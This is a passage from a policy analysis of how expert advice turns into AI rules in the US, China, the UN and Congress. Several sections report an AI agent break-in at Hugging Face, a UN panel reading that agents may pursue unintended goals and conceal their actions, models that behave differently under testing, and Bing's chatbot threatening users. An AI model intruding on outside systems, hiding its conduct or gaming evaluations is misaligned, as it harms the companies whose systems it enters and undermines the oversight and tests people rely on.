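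In one respect, this system is closer than Biden's order to what Alstott recommended in 2023, because the government can now hold back a model it considers unsafe. But Alstott also wanted independent assessments at every major stage of development, and there is no public evidence that the framework provides them. Outsiders also can't measure how long advice took to become policy, because they can't check whether a secret rule contains a particular recommendation. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the order continues the administration's usual preference for executive discretion over ordinary rulemaking. That discretion lets the government act quickly, but it leaves companies and advisers with no text to criticise.

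In September the pressure came from inside the industry. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic researcher's public resignation over the risk of superintelligence and a series of disclosures that AI models had broken into or probed outside systems. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord committing the companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

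Advisers, including California's working group, had been asking for outside checks for years, but the state legislature dropped the group's advice on them in 2025. The companies agreed to outside checks 17 days after Amodei's essay. The accord is voluntary and doesn't count as enactment. That same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that would have been binding.

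## China's expert advisers and its rules on generative AI, 2021 to 2026

China's government also regulates AI mostly without a vote in its legislature. Since 2021, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator and censor, has issued the main AI rules, usually jointly with other ministries. The CAC took three months to finalize its draft rule on generative AI. A general AI law, which the legislature would have to pass, has been in preparation since 2023.

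### Who advises the regulator

Most of what outsiders know about this advice comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who traced each part of the finished rules back to its origin, partly by talking to people who had advised on the drafts. According to his *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), the CAC has long experience of controlling online content but limited technical and legal expertise in AI, so it may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single rule.

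Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, singles out the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) as particularly influential. CAICT is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so it is more like Brazil's government-funded research institute than an independent body like CSET. Other advisers come from universities, such as the law scholar Zhang Linghan and an institute at Tsinghua University that studies how foreign governments regulate algorithms. Companies also employ policy researchers, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, has its own policy research institute.

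Committees bring China's expert advisers together. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance, led in practice by CAICT, to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. CAICT ran the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Within about a year the committee had drafted a pledge for companies to sign and technical requirements for the algorithms that recommend news. The first binding rule devoted to such algorithms came almost two years later.

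When the CAC writes a rule, some experts only comment, while others draft parts of the text, occasionally as members of a formal drafting group. The bureau in charge circulates the draft within the CAC and then to other ministries. The CAC then publishes it for public comment, by which time much of the advising is over. The ministries see the revised version again before it becomes final.

### Two earlier rules

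The rule on recommendation algorithms began with Toutiao, a news app from the company that later created TikTok. Toutiao chose stories by algorithm, and its founder said in 2016 that it needed no editor-in-chief. The Communist Party expects to decide which news is prominent, and in September 2017 the website of its newspaper, the People's Daily, published attacks on the app on three consecutive days. The CAC signed the rule more than four years later, on 31 December 2021.

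By then the rule covered much besides news. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu described how delivery apps set times so short that drivers ran red lights, and some died. The article drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists, and it caused an outcry. The rule requires companies to protect workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm, and people who advised on the draft told Sheehan that the article was the reason. The rule came just under 16 months after the article. Few cases anywhere have such direct evidence of a link between research and regulation, although the sociologists needed a journalist to get officials' attention.

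The rule also created the algorithm registry, in which companies must describe any algorithm that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and file an assessment of its security. Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, had publicly called for a registry in 2016, at least five years before the rule created one. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. The idea may have come from either of them or from neither, since China already had registries for websites and blockchains.

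The second rule dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or sound made with AI. In a May 2020 report, Tencent's institute argued that the word "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology and proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term state media had never used. Twenty months later, the CAC used it in the title of its draft rule. Tencent may have regretted this, because the institute had defined the term broadly to show off the technology's many uses. The CAC's definition was just as broad, so the rule covered AI-generated text as well as fake videos.

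### The generative AI measures

The CAC and two ministries signed the deep synthesis rule five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rule technically covered chatbots, but its drafters had been thinking about fake videos. Labeling is a sensible remedy for those but does less about a chatbot that gives politically unwelcome answers. The rule also applied only to services provided over the internet. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published a new draft rule covering almost the same technology.

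The draft required training data and output to be "true and accurate". Developers train language models on text from millions of websites and can't check all of it, and the models sometimes produce false statements. Sheehan called the requirement potentially insurmountable. Chinese scholars, companies and officials spent the following weeks debating how to keep control of content without badly damaging a young industry that the government wanted to be the world's leader by 2030.

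Seven agencies signed the final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, on 10 July. They now included the national planning agency and the science ministry, which both have reasons to want a large AI industry. The final text shows that the CAC retreated considerably from the earlier version.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Interim measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services for the public in China | The same, with an explicit exemption for research and internal use |
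| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective steps to improve it in these respects |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Banned output | Retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
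| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Only services that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law set a penalty | None of its own |

Regulators softened the accuracy requirement within 90 days of the public objections in April. The timing doesn't show whose objection, if any, led to the change, because ministries were bargaining over the text in the same months and the objection was so obvious that many people must have raised it independently.

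The measures kept the demand that AI content reflect "core socialist values" and reused large parts of the earlier rules. They required providers to meet the registration duties those rules had already created, so nobody had to design a new form, build a database or decide which office would run it.

| Rule | Draft published | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
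| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |

Companies had won a softer rule in July 2023, but some of the strictness returned through registration and testing. Officials began to withhold acceptance of a registration until they were satisfied that the model was safe, which made the registry work more like a licensing system. In October, a standards body published draft tests for models to pass before registering, which turned the rule's vague phrases into numerical thresholds. As Sheehan describes them, objectionable material could make up less than 4% of each training dataset, and over 90% of answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable.

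### Advice that nobody outside can see

Sheehan writes that most of the drafting of the two earlier rules "happened behind closed doors", and the same is largely true of the generative AI measures. The CAC does not always name the members of its drafting groups. Some scholars publicize their role, so the known advisers are partly those who chose to be known. The CAC also commissions reports for its own use, and because these have no publication date, outsiders cannot measure how quickly their advice becomes policy.

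Even the best-documented cases have gaps. Sheehan could not establish whether Tencent's lobbyists pressed officials to adopt the term "deep synthesis" or whether the drafters picked up a term already in use. Rejected advice is even harder to find, because experts have little reason to publicise proposals that the CAC turned down in private workshops. Experts also rarely propose anything that contradicts the stated wishes of President Xi Jinping. It would therefore be unwise to calculate a success rate for China's advisers.

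### The general AI law

In June 2023, while the CAC was revising its measures, the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would prepare a draft AI law for the legislature, the National People's Congress. Unlike the CAC's rules, the law would cover AI as a whole. Sheehan thought a draft might appear in late 2023 or 2024, with another six to eighteen months for revisions.

Before there was an official text, scholars published model laws that legislators could work from. In August 2023 a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published one that would require developers to get a permit for any kind of AI on a "negative list" of risky uses. In March 2024 a group including Zhang Linghan published a rival draft with special duties for "critical" AI.

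The State Council listed the AI law again in its plan for 2024, but in 2025 it no longer named the law and promised only to advance legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. The subject became more prominent again in 2026, when the State Council planned to speed up "comprehensive" AI legislation. The legislature's plan was more cautious. The responsible bodies would research and draft AI legislation, and lawmakers would review it if circumstances allowed. 法治日报's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an interview with two legal scholars in the state newspaper Legal Daily, quotes both plans, which were published on 11 May.

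One of the scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended waiting to pass a general AI law. He argued that AI is so varied that a law covering all of it could end up as empty principles, while narrow rules solve actual problems and court cases and local laws provide experience. He wanted lawmakers to first understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how the existing rules work in practice. This is reasonable advice, but the first condition is hard to meet while the technology is changing so quickly, and it could justify waiting almost indefinitely.

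China's planning agency said on 31 July that it would speed up the AI law, according to *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), from the technology news site IT之家. On 3 November it made a similar promise about "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report of the briefing by the business outlet 财新网 (Caixin), mentions no deadline and says China still has no national AI law. On 6 November, the legislature's standing committee ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

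Advisers are still producing drafts. In October Zhejiang University, which had helped to run the 2019 committee, published "version 1.0" of its own draft AI law. 财新网's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports that the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. These problems arise partly because China has regulated AI by adding one set of rules after another. Sheehan found that some companies had to make more than five registry filings for a single app.

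Without a national AI law, other institutions have been issuing their own rules and guidance. *AI立法地方探路* (瞭望, 2026) describes local AI laws as scouting the route for national ones. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, which tie a company's liability to how much control it had over the harm. *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (程, 2026) explains that judges can't refuse to decide a case on the grounds that the legislature hasn't written a law yet. On 26 November the National Data Administration published twelve draft measures on data for AI, which include encouraging companies to pay for data, according to *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (法治日报, 2026).

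The narrow rules can't fully replace a statute. *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (钟, 2026), an article from the prosecutors' newspaper, quotes a lawyer, Zeng Lin, on the low legal rank of the generative AI measures. A court can use them to judge how careful a developer should have been, but not as the direct basis for finding that the developer infringed a copyright. Zhi also wants the registry and security assessments moved into higher-ranking law. The measures are still called interim more than three years after they took effect.

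### Narrow rules or a lack of opposition?

China's general AI law has gone 41 months without being passed, even though the Communist Party controls the legislature as firmly as it controls the CAC. This is a problem for the common explanation that China acts quickly because nobody can vote against the government. Disagreement among ministries, and between the goals of control and growth, can evidently delay a law even without an opposition party.

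The tools and experience left by earlier rules explain more of the speed of China's generative AI measures than its political system does, since that system was the same for all three sets of rules. Counted from the first public alarm, the early rules were not especially quick, taking 51 months for recommendation algorithms and 45 for deepfakes. The generative AI measures took just over seven months from the release of ChatGPT. By 2023 the CAC had a registry, a set of definitions and officials who had spent years discussing the technology with experts. It was also in more of a hurry, because ChatGPT had alarmed and impressed the leadership, and three cases are too few to separate the two effects.

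The comparison with the general law also has a weakness. That law is broader than the CAC's rules and, unlike them, has to go through the legislature, so either difference could explain the delay. One episode suggests that breadth matters. In February 2019 a video that swapped one actress's face for another's spread across the Chinese internet, and by April a legislative subcommittee had added a ban on such fakes to its draft of the civil code. Chinese lawmakers can evidently act fast on a narrow point when a suitable bill is already under consideration, much as lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento did.

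The lack of legislative contest probably sets the upper limit on how quickly China can turn advice into rules. No Chinese rule faced anything like the EU's three years of negotiation or a governor's veto, and companies that disliked a draft could only lobby. But this advantage comes from power delegated to agencies as much as from one-party rule. The US Commerce Department wrote its 2022 chip controls in about six months, also without a vote.

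China's method works best for harms that its regulators already know. The other scholar in the Legal Daily interview, Dai Xin of Peking University, says China could write AI rules quickly because officials had already developed tools for regulating social media, online games and e-commerce. Those tools suit false news, fake faces and unlabelled content, but they would help the CAC less in writing a rule about, say, AI agents that break into other companies' computers.

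## The International AI Safety Report and the UN advisory body, 2023 to 2026

China's advisers work for a regulator that can turn their advice into rules, but two international groups that started work in late 2023 had no such regulator, and no legislature has to respond to either of them. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory body on how the world should govern AI. A week later, the governments at the Bletchley Park summit asked for a scientific report on AI safety.

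### A report that recommends nothing

The *International AI Safety Report* has authors from many countries, but Britain does much of the organising. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and the Crown owns the copyright. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the project, has ultimate responsibility for the text. Experts nominated by governments give only technical feedback, and nominating one doesn't commit a government to any policy.

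In the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues explain outside audits, incident reporting and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises stricter safeguards once its models reach some dangerous capability. They find little evidence of how well any of these measures work in practice, and they follow their rule against policy advice by not telling governments whether to require them.

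China is listed among the countries that nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition. The United States took part in the 2025 edition but is not on the list, although its developers produced nearly two thirds of the notable AI models of 2024. A report can lose the participation of the government whose companies it mostly describes, even if it makes no recommendations.

An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The team also published two short updates in October and November 2025, one on capabilities and one on safeguards, because AI was changing too quickly for one report a year. The second edition also dated quickly. It covered evidence published before December 2025, from which Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. In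 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People could still stop the agents, so this was not a loss of control as the February edition defined it, but a minister relying on that edition would have needed another update.

The Report makes no recommendations, so there is no time from advice to enactment to measure, and its influence on law is indirect. The best-documented case is in California, where the governor's expert working group used the first edition's uncertainty about the pace of AI to argue for disclosure laws. Eight months after the first edition came out, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which follows part of the group's advice. None of the law's specific rules came from the Report, which at most gave lawmakers, through the working group, a reason to require disclosure.

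The Report can't recommend rules, but its writers are free to do so elsewhere, and they carry its ideas into other work. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the lead writers of the California report, were both in the writing group for the Report's 2026 edition. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice.

### Seven recommendations, two institutions

Guterres's High-Level Advisory Body on AI made seven policy recommendations in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), all for new international arrangements and none for rules that AI developers would have to follow. The advisers were especially concerned about who takes part, and found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, had no place in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. Mills (2026) repeats this figure in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN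 Rules*.

The UN General Assembly responded on 26 August 2025 with a resolution that set out how two new bodies would be established and run (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025).

| Advisory body's proposal, September 2024 | General Assembly's resolution, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel, with a yearly report, quarterly research digests and extra reports on new risks | Created, with a yearly report and shorter briefs when the panel sees fit |
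| A policy dialogue on AI governance twice a year | Created, but meets once a year |
| An exchange for AI standards | Not included |
| A network to build AI skills and capacity | Not included |
| A global fund for AI | Not included |
| A global framework for AI data | Not included |
| An AI office in the UN secretariat | Not included |

Some of the other five proposals survive in a smaller form. In January 2025, the UN opened an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, whose work includes AI. Member states also asked Guterres to look into options for voluntary funding of AI capacity in poorer countries.

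The advice took just over 11 months to become a resolution, counting from the final report, but the advisers may not deserve all the credit. Diplomats had already put a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue into the first draft of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, in April 2024. Member states formally agreed to both that September, as CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* records, only days after the advisory body published its final report. The idea may still have come from the advisers, who had called for regular scientific assessments of AI in their interim report of December 2023. If that call was specific enough to count as the original advice, the process took 20 months.

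According to the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*, consultations on the details began on 17 January 2025, a first draft came out on 19 March, and diplomats held its fifth reading on 12 May. They were still changing the wording in June. One draft (UN, 2025) described the panel's work as "scientific assessments", and the next (UN, 2025) referred to "evidence-based" assessments from a panel with "balanced geographic representation". The negotiations lasted five months, a long time for a panel whose reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

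The UN created two institutions but set no limits on AI. The resolution imposes no duties on developers, and the panel's mandate excludes military AI. The lack of limits did not go against the advisory body's advice, since the body had considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce but had decided not to recommend one yet.

### The panel and the dialogue in 2026

Guterres chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 despite American objections. A US diplomat told the Assembly that her government would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and said the selection lacked transparency, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. The objection about ceding authority was strange because the panel has no authority over anyone, but governments that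 distrust the panel can ignore it.

Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need science that takes account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. The AI panel's design favours the scientists, because the UN doesn't review or approve their findings. Governments do approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), line by line. This is slow, but it makes the text harder for those governments to dismiss later.

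The AI panel has been quick, publishing a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 after first meeting on 3 March. Its 40 experts completed the report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The report's central warning is that current safeguards are failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reported the panel's estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double about two or three times between annual reports.

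Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it, even though the panel attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The definition matters because it is one of the few parts of a non-prescriptive report that legislators can copy directly. The EU took much of the AI Act's definition of AI from the OECD, which also cannot legislate.

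The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Three legal scholars compared the delegations' statements in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights in its statement. Many delegations called for some coordination of rules but said very little about where countries could work together to stop AI from threatening peace or security. The scholars thought wider access to AI was the only common theme that might produce commitments. The next meeting is in New York in May 2027.

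The panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in, released on 21 September, about two months after the event, may be its most useful work so far, though it is also its shortest. In the press release for the brief, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel co-chair Bengio named three conditions that could lead to a loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers didn't intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it to do so. He said that all three had come together over the summer in a real system rather than a laboratory. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it found that stopping these agents didn't guarantee that people could reliably control more capable ones. It also reviewed methods from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and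 independent scrutiny, which is about as close to a recommendation as its mandate allows.

In late November an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and address support for the panel and the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States, Britain and the EU objected. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had started. Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. The full Assembly still has to consider the draft in December.

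Fifteen months earlier, the UN General Assembly had created the panel and the dialogue without a vote. If member states now divide over a text that places no duties on developers, they are unlikely to agree soon on one that does. The history of climate policy suggests that agreement could take many years. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted a climate convention two years later. They didn't agree on binding emission targets until 1997, in the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect in 2005.

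### Acting before the evidence is firm

These arguments about institutions reflect an underlying dispute about how much a government needs to know before it regulates. The central problem is what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks a bad rule and waiting risks serious harm. The UN panel gave much the same warning in July, but Bengio helps lead both groups, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

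Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that waiting will by itself bring the better evidence that would justify it. Developers keep private much of what they know about their training data and about what went wrong in their own tests. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent scientists can't repeat the work. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to behave differently in each, so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

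Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a demand for firm evidence can become a way to delay. They accept that evidence is indispensable but think the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure, that have happened before, and that companies are willing to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's new Bing search chatbot sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other researchers couldn't learn from the episode. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth.

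Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print three unattributed quotations opposing regulation, from 1965, 1990 and 2024, and invite readers to guess which one is about AI. One article they criticize is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), in which Bommasani and sixteen others argue that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen, including Fei-Fei Li, who co-led California's working group, had company ties that the article didn't list. A note added later acknowledges that several authors have other affiliations, without naming them.

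The tobacco comparison is the weaker part of their case. Tobacco companies hid evidence they already had, whereas much of the evidence about future AI systems doesn't exist yet, and people can sincerely ask for it. The conflicts of interest are a reason to read the article carefully but don't show it is wrong.

Casper and colleagues are much more convincing when they distinguish substantive regulation, which restricts what a company may do, from process regulation, which makes the company document and disclose what it does. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They concede that poor evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it's a bad reason to postpone a disclosure rule, because disclosure is how the regulator gets the evidence. Disclosure works better when the missing facts are already in a company's files than when nobody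 has them. Disclosure rules also tend to cost less than bans and do less damage if they turn out to be unnecessary.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical for a different reason. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions", as Casper and colleagues quote them. Insurers can price car accidents from millions of past cases, but AI takeovers have no comparable record, nor a settled theory to use in its place. Forecasters therefore rely on judgement, and they differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median for forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. A government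 weighing a rule's costs against the harm it might prevent would estimate a benefit about eight times larger using the first number. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious possible harm without waiting for proof.

Their argument is strongest against rules that are burdensome and hard to reverse, such as a ban on releasing models that anyone can download and modify. If the estimate behind such a ban is wrong, the public loses the benefits of open research and a few large companies gain power. The argument is less persuasive as a general reason for inaction, because a risk that can't be calculated may still be large, and governments routinely prepare for wars whose probability nobody can calculate.

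The Hugging Face break-in actually happened, so a policy that responds to it needn't rest on a speculative estimate. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because the UN panel gave two readings of it. The default reading was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. This fits the argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that ordinary defences and institutions can handle most of the risks. The other reading, which the panel considered graver, was that current training methods can give agents goals of their own and lead them to hide what they are doing, in which case basic cybersecurity won't be enough.

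The two sides are closer on legislation than their rhetoric suggests. In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements, most of which Casper and colleagues would count as process regulation. Bommasani's California report also favoured disclosure. Casper, Kapoor and Bommasani were in the writing group for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. Such a range of contributors would probably have found it hard to agree on policy recommendations even if the rules had allowed them.

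There is still no agreement on how much evidence a government needs before it can stop a company from releasing a model. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited some releases, and Governor Newsom vetoed it partly because he wanted more evidence. SB 53, the disclosure law that replaced it, should supply some of that evidence, but it sets no standard for how much would justify a stricter law.

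## Recommendations not enacted in the US Congress and the UK, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the US Congress began collecting advice on how to regulate AI beyond its use by the military. By early December 2026 it had a roadmap, a task force report and a long list of bills, but it had passed no law that places safety duties on the developers of frontier models. The British government promised such a law in July 2024 but has not enacted one either. An estimate of how quickly advice becomes policy would omit these cases if it counted only enacted laws.

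### The Senate's forums and roadmap

In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with three other senators, two of them Republicans. More than 150 people took part, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, union leaders and civil rights advocates. The four senators published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the Senate roadmap.

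The roadmap asked committees to write laws but left most of the content to them. Its most specific request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, a figure that the National Security Commission on AI had proposed three years earlier. It was much vaguer about frontier models, asking committees to work out when the government should require developers to test a model before release. Nobody could enact that as a rule, so by the definition used here, time to enactment isn't measured from it.

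Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, said the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic". They thought evidence and ideas were already plentiful, and that the senators had diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. They wanted a law that makes companies show their products are safe before releasing them. They also feared that the $32 billion would mostly strengthen the companies that already own AI infrastructure.

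Schumer argued that most senators knew too little about AI to legislate well and would ask basic questions more freely in private. This is a respectable argument, since Congress has often been mocked for regulating technology it doesn't understand. He also told committees to move each bill as soon as it was ready and not to wait for one comprehensive law.

There was a delay, though Kak and Myers West offered no evidence that the senators intended one. Days before the first forum, two other senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, published a framework under which an independent body would license advanced models. Three years later the two were still asking their leaders for a vote on an AI bill. Kak and Myers West were also right that time was short, because Schumer's party lost the Senate six months after the roadmap came out. It is doubtful that a bill would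 have passed even without the forums, since Republicans controlled the House and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

### The House task force, and a count

The House of Representatives set up its own task force in February 2024, with twelve members from each party. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led it. In December 2024 the task force published a report with 89 recommendations. It favoured small steps, with existing agencies regulating AI in their own sectors, and advised Congress to study whether federal law should override state AI laws.

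Many of the 89 recommendations are for Congress to study, monitor or encourage something, so no count of those enacted can be very exact. The enacted law that most clearly matches a recommendation in either document is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The act came 12 months after the roadmap, which recommended that committees consider legislation on such images, and five months after the task force's report. Neither document contributed much to its passage, since teenage victims and their parents were already campaigning for a law and hardly anyone in Congress wanted to vote against it.

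The money Congress approved in January 2026 for the federal AI testing centre also fits the roadmap, which supported funding for testing. The annual defense bills contained further AI measures, but most concern the government's own use of AI. On a strict count, each document can therefore be credited with the same single stand-alone law. Congress has provided nothing close to $32 billion a year.

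The task force may yet have more influence through its members. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a bill that Obernolte drafted in 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and fellow task force member, builds on legislation developed under the task force. Rep. Don Beyer, a sponsor of a rival bill, was also a member, according to his office. Unlike members of a temporary commission, people who write a report and then stay in the legislature can keep promoting it there.

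### A think tank that wrote its own bill

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a small non-profit founded in Washington in 2023, published a model bill for Congress called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have created a federal agency for frontier AI and required developers of the riskiest systems to get a permit from it. It would also have required owners of large clusters of AI chips to register them. In an emergency, officials could have ordered a developer to stop. Makers of clearly harmless tools, such as weather forecasting software, could have claimed a quick exemption.

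Congress did not take up the bill. In 2025 the Center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published a series of essays on the forum LessWrong about what had gone wrong in his field. He estimated that AI governance in the United States had about three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He thought researchers had already produced good proposals, but these became what he called "orphaned policies" because too few people had the job of turning them into bill text and persuading legislators to vote for them.

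Green-Lowe had a stake in this conclusion because he was asking readers for donations at the time. The Center had failed to win enough support from the large funders of AI safety work, and it closed that year. Its record also counts against his argument, since it wrote the text and lobbied for it but got nothing enacted. He could fairly reply that a few staff with one year's funding were a poor test of that argument.

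Other cases partly support him. Draft text helped the national security commission get quick results from Congress, but it didn't prevent the veto of California's SB 1047. Draft text seems to remove one step from the process but do little to win a majority.

Some of the Center's ideas were back before Congress in December 2026. One bill would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and two others would let officials block dangerous models. There is no sign that the sponsors worked from the Center's text, and many other people had proposed licensing. If Congress passes a licensing law, it will be at least 32 months after the Center's bill, and the Center will no longer exist.

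### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft of their bill, then called the Great American AI Act, to get comments from "stakeholders, experts, and the public" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Within hours a House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft, saying that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer, *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, 2026). Lieu and Obernolte had led the House task force together, but they evidently still disagreed about what to enact after its report.

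Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, viewed the safety provisions more favorably. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called them the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone had proposed. But he judged that the bill as written would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main duties, which include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and which vary by the size of the developer. The bill would still have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

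That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a serious incident and a bill on incident reporting and audits came within weeks of each other. Kingdon describes policy windows as opening in roughly this way, but in early December there was still no federal statute in response.

Political alarm peaked only in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Hawley and Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the danger, and asked for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The House had almost no time left to act before a six-week recess that would end after the November elections. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI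 Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Political opposition was a bigger obstacle than the calendar, which congressional leaders can change. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, who decides what the House votes on, thought the warnings were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of AI companies in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). President Trump called the danger a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Republican senators were less dismissive, but several told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch.

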